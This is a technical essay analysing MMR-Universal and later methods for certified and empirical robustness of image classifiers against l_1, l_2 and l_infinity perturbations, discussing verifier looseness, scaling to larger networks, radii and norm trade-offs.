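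The l_infinity figures for these two networks appear to come from the relaxation alone. The exact verifier might have reduced the first network's 100%, and that network had better l_1 certificates than MMR-Universal. The second network's failure doesn't depend on this, because the paper never used the exact verifier for l_1 or l_2. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training in l_infinity can't replace the l_infinity penalty under the relaxation, but not how it would perform under the exact verifier.

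### Certificates for the other values of p

The paper claims robustness "against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1" in its title, and its conclusion calls MMR-Universal the first method with guarantees for all of these norms. The experiments certify robustness for p = 1, 2 and infinity. The resulting guarantee for any other p depends on the radius.

A claim of guarantees in every l_p norm is easy to satisfy if it specifies no radius, because an l_infinity certificate of radius 0.1 is also a certificate of radius 0.1 for every other p. The MNIST network trained for l_infinity with Wong and Kolter's method therefore already had guarantees in all norms, with a certified error of 4.4%. MMR-Universal adds larger radii for small p (1 in l_1 and 0.3 in l_2 on MNIST), and the older network lacks certificates only at these radii.

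For a p between the tested values, the certificates guarantee robustness within the largest l_p ball that fits inside the union of the three balls. If the hull condition of Theorem 4.1 also holds for the image, the guarantee extends to the largest l_p ball inside the convex hull. The following table gives both radii for p = 1.5 and p = 4, calculated from the radii in the experiments rather than measured by Croce and Hein.

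| Data set | p | Radius from the three certificates | Radius from the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 0.324 | 0.464 |
| MNIST | 4 | 0.102 | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 0.180 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.0138 | 0.0313 |

On MNIST, a perturbation outside all three balls must change some pixel by more than 0.1, have a Euclidean length above 0.3 and add up to more than 1. The smallest such perturbation in l_4 norm changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.0101. Its length is 0.3 and its sum about 8, so the l_1 certificate contributes nothing. Its l_4 norm is 0.102, barely more than the 0.100 that the l_infinity certificate gives by itself, whereas the hull radius is 1/10^(3/4), or 0.178. On CIFAR-10, the l_2 certificate makes more difference, since without it the radius from the union of the balls would be only 0.0081 for p = 4.

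The verifiers do not check the hull condition, and they can certify an image even if many units switch. The certified error of 20.8% on MNIST therefore applies only to perturbations within the union of the three balls. The certified error for an l_4 ball of radius 0.178 could be higher.

Existing tools could have measured that error. One could run the relaxation for p = 4 at a radius of 0.178, though each new p would need a new run. One could also certify the hull itself. Wong and Kolter's bound depends on the allowed set only through the most that a perturbation in it can change a linear function with weights v. For the hull, this is the larger of ε_1·‖v‖_infinity and ε_infinity·‖v‖_1, as with affine attacks on a linear classifier. Replacing ε‖v‖_q with this quantity throughout, including where the method computes the bounds on each unit's input, would give one certificate for all p at the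 hull radii. The certified error could not be lower than the one the same relaxation gives for the l_1 and l_infinity balls together, because the hull contains both.

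## Why the guarantees were shown only on small networks

The MMR-Universal network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. An 18-layer residual network, a common choice for CIFAR-10, has about 90 times as many hidden units. Larger networks are harder to certify because the penalty requires a weight vector for every hidden unit, each extra unit adds another hyperplane somewhere around each picture, and verifiers become slower or less precise.

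### Counting the units

The filters in the two convolutional layers are 4 × 4 pixels and move two pixels at a time, so each layer halves the height and width of its input. For a 28 × 28 MNIST digit, the first layer has 16 grids of 14 × 14 units and the second has 32 grids of 7 × 7, so the network has 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804 hidden units. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 input values, and the network has 4,096 + 2,048 + 100 = 6,244 hidden units. Both totals match those of Wong and colleagues, who call this architecture "Small".

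Wong and colleagues' "Large" architecture has four convolutional layers of 32, 32, 64 and 64 filters and two fully connected layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10 it has 62,464 hidden units, ten times as many as Small. On MNIST the layer sizes add up to 48,064, but the paper gives 28,064, probably a misprint. They also trained a residual network, which has skip connections between layers, with 107,496 units on CIFAR-10.

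### A weight vector for every unit

The penalty measures the distance to a unit's hyperplane using the unit's weight vector v_j, which has one entry per input value. Beyond the first layer, this vector depends on which earlier units are active, so training must recompute it for each picture. On CIFAR-10, the Small network has 6,244 vectors of 3,072 entries, or about 19.2 million numbers per picture. At four bytes per number, the vectors for a batch of 128 pictures take 9.8 GB.

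Most of those numbers are zero. A unit in the first layer depends only on a 4 × 4 patch in three colours, which is 48 input values, and a unit in the second layer depends on a 10 × 10 patch, or 300 values. Only the 100 fully connected units depend on the whole picture. Code that stored only the numbers for the inputs each unit depends on would need about 1.1 million per picture, a seventeenth of the full amount.

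Deep networks benefit less because the patch grows with every layer. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of the 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), which has 557,056 ReLUs, the patch covers nearly the whole image by the middle of the network. The table gives the storage for the weight vectors alone, calculated from the layer sizes.

| Network and data set | Hidden units | Numbers per picture, full vectors | Numbers per picture, patches only | Batch of 128, patches only |
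|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, MNIST | 4,804 | 3.8 million | 0.29 million | 0.15 GB |
| Small, CIFAR-10 | 6,244 | 19.2 million | 1.1 million | 0.57 GB |
| Large, CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 192 million | 13 million | 6.6 GB |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 557,056 | 1.7 billion | 0.4 to 0.5 billion | 200 to 260 GB |

Training needs more memory than this, because it also has to compute gradients through the vectors. The code that Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) released for MMR defines the penalty as a TensorFlow computational graph, which TensorFlow differentiates automatically. By default, TensorFlow keeps the intermediate results until it has used them. Smaller batches would save memory, but each pass through the training set would take more steps.

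Computing the vectors also takes time, which Croce and colleagues describe as "only a small overhead" on an ordinary forward pass. This is right for a network with one hidden layer, where the vectors of the hidden units are the rows of the first weight matrix. On such a network, their method computed its bounds and exact distances for the traffic signs in 1,701 seconds, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,327 seconds.

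The overhead is larger in networks with more layers. An ordinary pass multiplies each layer's weights by one vector, but computing the vectors v_j requires multiplying those weights by a matrix with a column for every input value. For the Small network on CIFAR-10, an ordinary pass takes about 0.9 million multiplications. Computing the v_j takes about 90 million if the code skips every zero, and about 2.2 billion if it skips none. A graphics processor does many multiplications at once, so the running time grows by less than the number of multiplications does.

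MMR-Universal pushes away only the nearest 5% to 20% of the region hyperplanes. This could reduce the compute needed for the gradient, but the method must still calculate the norm of every vector to find the nearest hyperplanes.

### Estimating the norms from random projections

Wong and colleagues had a similar problem with the relaxation of Wong and Kolter. For l_infinity, the relaxation's bound contains l_1 norms of certain vectors. To compute these vectors, the method sends an example through a modified network once for each input value and once for each unstable unit, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

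They estimated the norms instead. If we multiply each entry of a vector v by an independent random number from the standard Cauchy distribution and add up the results, the sum also has a Cauchy distribution, and the median of its absolute value is exactly ‖v‖_1. Repeating this r times and taking the median of the r absolute values gives an estimate of the norm. The method only has to send r random vectors through the network, so for a fixed r the work grows linearly with the number of units.

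The estimates were good enough for training. The Small network on MNIST had a certified l_infinity error of 4.99% at a radius of 0.1 when trained with 50 projections, compared with 4.48% when trained with the exact bound. Even 10 projections gave comparable test results, and training then used less than 700 MB of memory and took less than a minute per pass through the training set. Certification needs no gradients, so it can still use the exact bound.

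On CIFAR-10 with 50 projections, one pass took 48 seconds for Small, 466 for Large and 1,685 for the residual network. Large has ten times as many units as Small and took about ten times as long. The residual network has 17 times as many units as Small but took 35 times as long, so the number of units only roughly predicts the running time.

The same estimate would work for the l_infinity half of MMR-Universal, where the distance to a hyperplane has ‖v_j‖_1 in its denominator. Sending r random vectors through the network's current affine function would estimate this norm for every unit at once. For ResNet-18 with r = 50, that means about 28 million numbers per image instead of at least 400 million.

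The l_1 distance is harder, because its denominator is ‖v_j‖_infinity, the largest absolute weight. The Cauchy distribution works for the l_1 norm and the normal distribution works for the l_2 norm, but no distribution has the corresponding property for norms above l_2. Replacing ‖v_j‖_infinity with ‖v_j‖_2, which is never smaller, would never overstate the distance, but could understate it by a factor of up to √d. For the hyperplane in the first section, with one weight of 1 and 783 weights of 0.1, the computed l_1 distance would be about a third of its true value.

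The median estimate is also noisy. Its typical error is about 22% with 50 projections and 50% with 10. Wong and colleagues add their estimates into one bound, but MMR would use them to pick the nearest hyperplanes. It would often pick hyperplanes whose norms were overestimated, so the penalty would apply to many of the wrong ones.

Sampling a random subset of the hidden units at each step would also take less computation. However, a sample of 1% of the units has only a 1% chance of including the nearest hyperplane, which determines the boundary distance. Sampling would work better with a penalty that averages over all units, like ROLL from Lee and colleagues. Neither MMR paper describes random projections or sampling of units, so how well they would work with the MMR penalty is unknown.

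### More hyperplanes around each picture

A penalty that took less computation would still have more hyperplanes to move in a larger network. Suppose, as a simplification, that the distances from a picture to N hyperplanes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and D. The nearest hyperplane is then D/(N + 1) away on average. Going from the Small network's 6,244 units to ResNet-18's 557,056 would bring the nearest hyperplane about 89 times closer.

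This ratio is not a prediction for a network trained with MMR, because real hyperplanes are not independent and the penalty is designed to push them away from the training pictures. The calculation does show why the boundary distance is hard to increase, since a single nearby hyperplane is enough to keep it small, however far away the others are.

Convolutional layers make it harder to move hyperplanes separately. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, each filter produces 256 units with the same weights, applied to different patches of the picture. Any change to the filter moves all 256 hyperplanes, and they are all far from the picture only if no patch brings the filter's output close to zero. A photograph contains many different patches, so some are likely to do so. This may partly explain why the region-based guarantee was exact for at most 0.09% of pictures on convolutional networks,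 but for nearly all traffic signs on fully connected ones.

Some hyperplanes have to pass between training pictures, or the network would be an affine classifier on the data. A unit that is active for every picture, or inactive for every picture, adds only an affine function. The penalty can only widen the gaps on either side of the hyperplanes that pass between pictures.

Training for certificates can also leave much of a larger network unused. Wong and colleagues found that their robust loss acts as a strong regulariser, and that many filters and weights typically become exactly zero. Croce and colleagues found that their MNIST network trained with MMR had very sparse filters, even in the second convolutional layer, where networks trained by other methods had less sparse ones. They suggest that this sparsity matters for tight certificates and fast verification.

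Bigger networks therefore lowered the certified error of Wong and colleagues' method less than one might expect. At an l_infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the error was 52.75% for Small, 46.59% for Large and 46.11% for the residual network. Going from Small to Large increased the number of units tenfold and lowered the error by about six points. The residual network has 45,000 more units than Large, but its error was only half a point lower.

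A cascade is a sequence of networks in which each one handles only the pictures that the earlier ones could not certify. A cascade of Small networks had a certified error of 39.35%, well below that of the single residual network. It was less accurate on unaltered pictures, where its test error was also 39.35%, compared with 31.72% for the residual network. A cascade trained with MMR-Universal would need no more memory than its largest member if the networks were trained one after another. The cascade could stop at a network only if that network certified the picture in all three norms.

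### How much of the robustness a verifier can prove

Croce and colleagues reported the average certified l_2 radius and the average size of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation for the small convolutional network and the two fully connected networks, which have 1,024 units each. Most of the certified radii came from Wong and Kolter's relaxation. Dividing the certified radius by the perturbation size gives a rough measure of how much of the apparent robustness is provable.

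| Data set and training | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 35% | 19% | 4% |
| MNIST, MMR | 41% | 32% | 22% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 58% | 17% | 14% |
| Traffic signs, MMR | 100% | 96% | 15% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 34% | 11% | 9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MMR | 59% | 58% | 19% |

With ordinary training, the provable share falls sharply as the network gets deeper, even with the same number of units, as one would expect if the slack of the relaxation builds up from layer to layer. MMR prevents most of that loss on the fully connected networks. It helps much less on the convolutional network, which has four to five times as many units on MNIST. There MMR raised the certified radius from 0.04 to 0.38, but the perturbations found by the attack still averaged 1.70.

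The difference is clearest on the traffic signs. With MMR, the certified radius was 0.69 with one hidden layer, 0.64 with ten, and only 0.09 on the convolutional network. The attack distances varied much less, at 0.69, 0.67 and 0.59. Unless the attack missed much smaller perturbations, the convolutional network's certified radius is therefore small mainly because its robustness is hard to prove.

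The number of units may not be the only cause, because convolutional and fully connected networks also differ in how they share weights. Croce and colleagues also chose these MMR networks to have about the same test error as ordinary ones, which limited how strong the penalty could be. The convolutional traffic-sign network chosen this way had a test error of 7.40%, while the one in their main l_2 comparison had a test error of 14.22% and much better certificates.

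An exact verifier avoids the slack, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. How hard a case is depends mostly on the number of unstable units. According to the released instructions, the full l_infinity evaluation of 100 pictures takes an estimated six minutes for an MNIST network trained with MMR and adversarial training. Verification can take a long time for networks with ordinary training or adversarial training alone, and for these the instructions recommend trying five pictures first.

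More regularisation does not always speed up verification. On the convolutional MNIST network, the exact verifier became faster as Croce and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 2, but slower again at 3. They explain that the network had become less robust, which made pictures harder to certify. In l_2, the verifier reached its 120-second limit on almost every picture, even on these small networks.

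### MMR-Universal with ten times as many units

Croce and Hein trained bigger MMR-Universal networks with the Large architecture and the same radii, but these brought no significant improvement. Verification takes more computation as networks grow, so they certified these networks with the relaxation alone, which raised the union errors.

The l_1 and l_2 errors allow a fairer comparison, because the small networks' certificates in those norms also came from the relaxation alone. Each cell gives the percentage for the Small network, then for the Large one.

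| Data set | Test error | Certified error, l_1 | Certified error, l_2 | Attack error, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.04 / 2.20 | 20.8 / 11.2 | 10.4 / 6.9 | 12.4 / 8.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.57 / 19.20 | 52.4 / 47.6 | 37.4 / 34.2 | 43.5 / 43.7 |
| Traffic signs | 15.98 / 17.40 | 51.5 / 54.8 | 34.6 / 36.9 | 51.6 / 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.96 / 45.09 | 63.4 / 63.3 | 53.6 / 48.9 | 63.8 / 57.1 |

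On MNIST, the larger network did better on every measure, and its certified l_1 error was almost half that of the smaller one. It also had better certificates in both norms on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, its l_2 error was nearly five points lower, but its l_1 error hardly changed. On the traffic-sign data, it was worse in both norms. So the relaxation does not always give worse certificates on a larger and deeper network.

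In l_infinity, the relaxation left wide gaps between the error that attacks reached and the certified error. On the larger MNIST network, these were 8.8% and 48.8%. The gap was about 21 points on Fashion-MNIST, 11 on the traffic signs and 12 on CIFAR-10. On the small networks, the exact verifier had left almost no gap in l_infinity. Croce and Hein plot the small networks' l_infinity errors under the relaxation alone during training but don't list the final values, so readers can only estimate from the curves how much of the difference comes from network size.

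Even with a better l_infinity verifier, the certified error for the union could not fall below the certified error in l_1 unless the l_1 certificates also improved. On MNIST, the larger network's union error could therefore fall from 48.8% to 11.2% at best, compared with 20.8% for the small network, which has a tenth as many units. The larger network could at best reach 47.6% on Fashion-MNIST, against 52.9% for the small one, and 63.3% on CIFAR-10, against 64.6%, a gain of only about one point. On the traffic signs, its error would still be at least 54.8%, which is worse than the small network's 52.4%.

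The largest network in the paper's experiments has about 62,000 hidden units, but no theorem shows that larger networks cannot have certificates in several norms. Croce and Hein have released their MMR-Universal models, so anyone with a stronger verifier can retest them without retraining.

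## Why the guarantees were shown only at small radii

On CIFAR-10, an l_infinity radius of 2/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Croce and Hein tested one set of radii per data set and did not report results for a series of larger radii. A fixed network's robust error cannot fall as the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Any estimate of how fast the certified error of MMR-Universal would rise is an inference from the form of the penalty and from measurements on other networks.

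### How much room a unit has to switch

The hyperplanes that make a network non-linear on the data have to pass between training images, and MMR-Universal requires more distance on either side of them as the radius grows.

A unit in the first layer has input w·z + b, where z is a patch of the picture with n values between 0 and 1. Over all possible patches, this input spans a range of length ‖w‖_1. An l_infinity perturbation of size ε can move it by up to ε‖w‖_1 in either direction, so the unit is stable around every training picture only if its input for each one lies outside a band of width 2ε‖w‖_1 centred on zero. This band is a fraction 2ε of the range. For an l_1 perturbation of size ε_1, the band has width 2ε_1‖w‖_infinity, which is at least a fraction 2ε_1/n of the range, and more if the weights differ in magnitude.

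| Data set | Values per patch | Share of range excluded, l_infinity | Share of range excluded, l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 20% | at least 12.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 3.1% | at least 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48 | 1.6% | at least 8.3% |

These shares grow in proportion to the radius. At an l_infinity radius of 0.4 on MNIST, the band takes up 80% of the range, and at 0.5 all of it. No classifier could be robust at 0.5, because a uniformly grey picture would lie in the ball around every digit.

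On the colour data sets, l_1 is always the stricter norm for a first-layer unit. The l_1 band is wider than the l_infinity band whenever ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_infinity is smaller than ε_1/ε_infinity. On CIFAR-10, ε_1/ε_infinity is 255, but ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_infinity cannot exceed 48 because the unit has 48 weights.

A unit that depends on a single pixel can be robust in one norm but vulnerable in another. Tramèr and Boneh found such units in MNIST networks after adversarial training for l_infinity at a radius of 0.3. Some first-layer filters had become thresholds that switch when a pixel passes 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so an l_infinity attacker can rarely switch these units. An l_1 attacker can switch one by changing a single pixel by a little over 0.3. Their l_infinity network kept 91.1% accuracy under l_infinity attack, but only 12.1% under l_1 attack at a radius of 10.

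### Stable units at larger radii

Tjeng and colleagues increased the radius while keeping the network fixed, and counted the units that the verifier could not prove stable. For a network that Wong and Kolter had trained at a radius of 0.1, the count rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. It rose more gradually for two fully connected networks trained by other methods.

Retraining for the larger radius restores stability but lowers accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues also verified networks of the same small architecture, each trained with Wong and Kolter's method and tested at its own l_infinity radius.

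| Radius | Units not proven stable, out of 4,804 | Test error | Exact robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 121 | 1.89% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 116 | 4.23% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 151 | 11.40% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 173 | 26.13% | 48.98% |

At every radius, more than 96% of the units were stable on average. The verifier reached a definite answer for every picture, taking 3.5 to 7.3 seconds on average. So these networks did not become much harder to verify as the radius grew, but they made about fourteen times as many ordinary mistakes at 0.4 as at 0.1.

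The share of stable units in the same state (active or inactive) also rose, from about two thirds at 0.1 to 94% at 0.4. One of the paper's tables appears to swap the labels for the two states, but the larger group is probably the inactive one, since Wong and colleagues found that their training sets many filters to zero. If so, the network at 0.4 classified a typical digit with about 279 stable active units and 173 unstable ones.

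A larger network had the same problem on CIFAR-10. The residual network of Wong and colleagues had a test error of 31.72% when trained for a radius of 2/255. Tjeng and colleagues found that the version trained for 8/255 had a test error of 72.93% and a robust error between 77.29% and 77.60%. More than 98% of that version's units were provably stable.

All of these networks were trained for l_infinity and without MMR. MMR-Universal targets stable units more directly, and in two norms, so it probably suffers the same loss. The nearest comparison for several norms at once comes from adversarial training on MNIST. Croce and Hein's network for all three norms had an attack error of 4.9% at radii of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The best network of Tramèr and Boneh had an attack error of 47.6% at 10, 2 and 0.3. The networks and attacks differed, so the two figures show only roughly how error grows with radius.

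### A weak verifier or a weak network

A high certified error can come from a weak verifier or a weak network, and the attack error helps distinguish them. For the small MMR-Universal networks, the table splits the certified error for the union of the three balls into three parts, in percent. The first two parts are approximate because the test error covers the full test set.

| Data set | Wrong without an attack | Broken by an attack | Undecided |
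|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18.6 | 24.9 | 9.4 |
| Traffic signs | 16.0 | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 16.8 | 0.8 |

A better verifier could help only with the undecided pictures. For the small networks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, a perfect verifier could certify at most eight more pictures out of 1,000, so the high certified errors there are almost entirely due to the networks. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, which Croce and Hein certified with the relaxation alone, the gap was 12.8 points.

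On MNIST, by contrast, all 84 undecided digits lack a proof in l_1, whether or not they also lack one in another norm. In l_1, attacks raised the error to 6.4%, while the certified error was 20.8%. A perfect l_1 verifier could lower the union error from 20.8% to 12.4% at best.

The l_1 gap is even wider on Fashion-MNIST, from 25.0% to 52.4%. Closing it would help the union much less, since l_infinity attacks already raise the error to 43.5%. On CIFAR-10, the seven-point l_1 gap hardly affects the union, because attacks in the other norms succeed on most of the images that lack an l_1 certificate.

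Some of the undecided digits may be vulnerable, in which case the attacks were too weak. Both of the l_1 attacks that Croce and Hein used follow gradients, and Tramèr and Boneh showed that such attacks can perform badly on MNIST. Their l_infinity network kept 66.9% accuracy against their gradient-based l_1 attack but only 15.0% against the pointwise attack, which uses no gradients. On a black pixel, a threshold unit is inactive and its gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't show that a larger change would activate the unit. It is unknown whether MMR-Universal networks contain such units, and Croce and Hein report no gradient-free l_1 attack on them.

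### Why the l_1 and l_2 certificates are looser

The shape of the balls probably explains why the exact verifier was practical only in l_infinity. An l_infinity ball is a box in which each pixel varies independently, so interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on the first layer. The smallest box around the l_1 ball on MNIST, however, covers the whole range of pixel values, so bounds computed from it are nearly useless.

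The relaxation of Wong and Kolter works for any l_p ball, but it can also be looser in l_1 and l_2. Suppose ten black pixels each feed a separate unit, ReLU(x_i − 0.5), and the next layer sums their outputs. The attacker has a radius of 1 and, for simplicity, no limits on pixel values. The table gives the largest sum the attacker can reach and the upper bounds from the two methods.

| Norm | True maximum | Relaxation | Interval arithmetic |
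|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 5 |
| l_2 | 0.5 | 3.29 | 5 |
| l_infinity | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In all three norms, each unit's input can range from −1.5 to 0.5, so all ten units are unstable. An l_infinity attacker can raise every pixel to 1 and get an output of 0.5 from each unit, but an l_1 attacker can raise only one pixel that far.

The relaxation replaces each ReLU with a triangle, which allows an output of up to (x_i + 1)/4. This is 0.25 for an unchanged pixel, so the ten units can contribute 2.5 before the attacker changes any pixel, and the l_1 budget adds another 0.25. The triangles treat the units separately, so the bound does not account for the attacker being unable to switch them all on at once. With 100 pixels, the true l_1 maximum would still be 0.5, but the relaxation would give 25.25.

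The measured gaps between attack error and certified error are consistent with this explanation. Across the four data sets, they range from 1.8 to 27.4 points in l_1, from 0.3 to 13.1 in l_2, and from 0 to 0.8 in l_infinity. The l_infinity gaps are small partly because the verifier is exact.

### The accuracy price on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the test error was 23.29% with ordinary training, 35.41% with adversarial training in all three norms, and 46.96% with MMR-Universal. About half of the added error therefore comes with training for several norms and half with making the result provable, although adversarial training and MMR-Universal also differ in other ways. Misclassified test points count towards the certified error, so MMR-Universal's certified accuracy could not exceed about 53% even with a perfect verifier. A larger training radius would probably lower that limit.

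The data do not seem to require such a high error at these radii. Tramèr and Boneh's wide residual network classified 91.2% of pictures correctly without an attack and 61.1% under l_1 and l_infinity attacks. The l_1 and l_infinity balls they used contain all three of the balls that Croce and Hein used on CIFAR-10, where MMR-Universal certified 35.4% of the pictures. The 61.1% is not proven, and stronger attacks might lower it. Still, the difference suggests that the small network and its need for stable units matter more than any conflict between the norms.

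### A trade-off that no classifier can avoid

At large enough radii, robustness in different norms can conflict for every classifier. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the artificial data from their affine-attack example. In that data, both labels are equally likely, the feature x_0 usually equals the label y, and the other d features are normally distributed around yη, with η = 2/√d.

Suppose one attacker has an l_infinity radius of 2η and another has an l_1 radius of 2. By the theorem, every classifier's error, averaged over the two attackers, is at least 50%, which is no better than always returning the same label.

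The proof needs only one perturbation from each attacker:

1. The l_infinity attacker subtracts 2yη from each of the d features. They now have the distribution that belongs to the opposite label, while x_0 stays the same.
2. The l_1 attacker replaces x_0 with −x_0 and leaves the other features alone.
3. An input with label +1 after the first attack has exactly the same distribution as an input with label −1 after the second. In both, x_0 points to +1 and the other features point to −1.
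4. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to 100%.

Each attacker is easy to resist on its own. With d = 784, the l_infinity radius is about 0.143. A classifier that uses only the sign of x_0 has an error of 2.3% against the l_infinity attacker, and one that uses only the sum of the other features has an error of about 2.7% against the l_1 attacker.

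The theorem applies to MMR-Universal as to any other classifier, and a better verifier would not change that. But it holds only for the artificial data, which Tramèr and Boneh describe as much simpler than real data, and it depends on the radii. In the affine-attack example, where the l_infinity radius is 3/√d instead of 4/√d, a classifier can limit its error against the union to 35%. On real images, Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off, usually 5 to 10 percentage points more error than training for one attack. Nobody has shown at which radii, if any, the trade-off on MNIST or CIFAR-10 would become as severe as on the artificial data.

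The affine-attack example also limits the hull theorem behind MMR-Universal. In that example, no classifier gets more than half of the inputs right against an attacker who can use the whole hull, so the condition of Theorem 4.1 cannot hold at those radii for more than half of the inputs. Separate certificates for the two balls could still cover 65% or more. The limit therefore applies to guarantees from linear regions, but not to the ball-by-ball certificates that Croce and Hein reported.

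### What the verifiers cannot express

Other theorems limit the method of proof. Interval arithmetic passes a lower and an upper bound for each value through the network, without tracking how the values depend on one another. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) is always 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 0.5 and 1.5 from one between 1.5 and 2.5, which gives only the bounds 0 and 2. The relaxation would give the exact answer because both units are stable.

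*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives the first proofs that such failures are a basic limitation, and concludes that requiring a network to be analysable with intervals is severely limiting. This constrains methods that train networks for interval proofs, but not MMR-Universal, whose l_infinity certificates use interval arithmetic only to prepare the exact search.

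The relaxation also has a limit, and this one affects the l_1 and l_2 certificates. A single-neuron relaxation handles each ReLU separately, and the triangle is the most precise relaxation of this kind. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the triangle is exact for some functions of one variable where interval arithmetic is not. It also proves that the triangle analysis is not exact for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, however the network encodes it. For example, a network can compute max(x, y) as y + ReLU(x − y). If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, but the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5.

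This theorem limits the relaxation, but not what an MMR-Universal network can compute or what the exact verifier can prove about it. The relaxation can still produce certificates, because a certificate needs only a positive bound on the margin, and a loose bound can be positive. Its analysis of max(x, y) is exact wherever the unit is stable, away from the line x = y. MMR-Universal is designed to keep such lines away from the training images, but as the radius grows, more balls cross them and the looseness of the relaxation begins to affect what it can certify.

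Multi-neuron relaxations consider several ReLUs together. In the example with ten pixels, treating all ten units as one group would give the exact l_1 maximum of 0.5. The first such method, k-ReLU, is sometimes no better than the triangle relaxation, so *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) analyses a stronger version that covers up to k output units jointly. If no layer has more than k units, this version is as precise as any relaxation that works one layer at a time. The small MNIST network would need a k of 3,136, the width of its first layer, to meet that condition. Smaller groups might still tighten the l_1 bounds, and the 84 undecided digits would be a natural test.

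## 2020 to 2023: larger models with weaker kinds of assurance

Croce and Hein later wrote that MMR-Universal works only for "small network architectures and relatively small radii". To handle larger networks, researchers accepted weaker assurance. Some still used geometry to guide training, but tested robustness with attacks instead of proving it. Others accepted a guarantee that has a small probability of being wrong, which they obtained by adding random noise to copies of the image and taking a vote among the network's predictions.

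### Training on l_1 and l_infinity only

Adversarial training works on networks of any size, but covering three norms normally takes two to three times as long as covering one. Croce and Hein's *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* presents a faster method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which leaves l_2 out of training.

Their CIFAR-10 radii were 12 in l_1, 0.5 in l_2 and 8/255 in l_infinity, which are six, five and four times those of MMR-Universal. The ratio of the l_1 radius to the l_infinity radius is 382.5, so the largest l_2 ball inside the hull has radius

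12 / √(382 + 0.5²) ≈ 0.614.

The paper prints 0.6178, but its formula gives 0.614. The union of the two balls contains an l_2 ball of radius only 0.218. The target of 0.5 lies between 0.218 and 0.614, so the argument for skipping l_2 depends entirely on the hull.

E-AT usually starts from a network that already resists attacks in one norm, and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further:

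1. For each batch of pictures, choose l_1 or l_infinity at random. The probability of choosing a norm is the network's recent training error under attack in that norm, divided by the sum of the two errors.
2. Attack the batch in the chosen norm with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
3. Update the network's weights on the attacked pictures.

A network with error rates of 92% in l_1 and 52% in l_infinity, for example, would train on l_1 attacks about 64% of the time. Training uses only one attack per picture, so an epoch takes about as long as in single-norm training.

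Croce and Hein compared E-AT with four other methods, MAX, AVG, SAT and MSD, on an 18-layer residual network previously robust only in l_infinity. MAX and AVG are the strategies of Tramèr and Boneh. SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. MSD tries a step in every norm at each stage of the attack and keeps the most damaging one. Union accuracy is the share of pictures the network classifies correctly under every attack in all three norms, or 100% minus the attack error.

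| Three epochs of fine-tuning, CIFAR-10 | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy without attack | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.7% | 7.7% |
| SAT | 161 | 83.5% | 41.0% |
| AVG | 479 | 84.2% | 40.6% |
| MAX | 466 | 82.2% | 42.2% |
| MSD | 306 | 82.2% | 42.6% |
| E-AT | 160 | 82.7% | 42.2% |

E-AT matched MAX in about a third of the time. The adaptive sampling made no difference here, since E-AT reached 42.2% both with it and when choosing the norms with equal probability. In training from random weights, E-AT scored slightly lower than MAX, at 42.4% against 44.0%.

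### Fine-tuning large networks

E-AT needed little enough computation to make much larger networks practical. The largest was a residual network with 70 layers, each 16 times the usual width. Three epochs of E-AT raised its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 8.1% to 51.2%, measured on 1,000 test images. Accuracy under l_1 attack rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, while accuracy under l_infinity attack fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. With extra training images, each epoch took over 10,000 seconds, so the run took more than eight hours.

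Croce and Hein also fine-tuned networks on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose radii of 255 in l_1, 2 in l_2 and 4/255 in l_infinity, for which the hull's l_2 radius is almost exactly 2. One epoch took about 13.5 hours. Fine-tuning raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer that also uses convolutions, from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its accuracy without an attack from 72.8% to 68.0%. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier multi-norm results on ImageNet.

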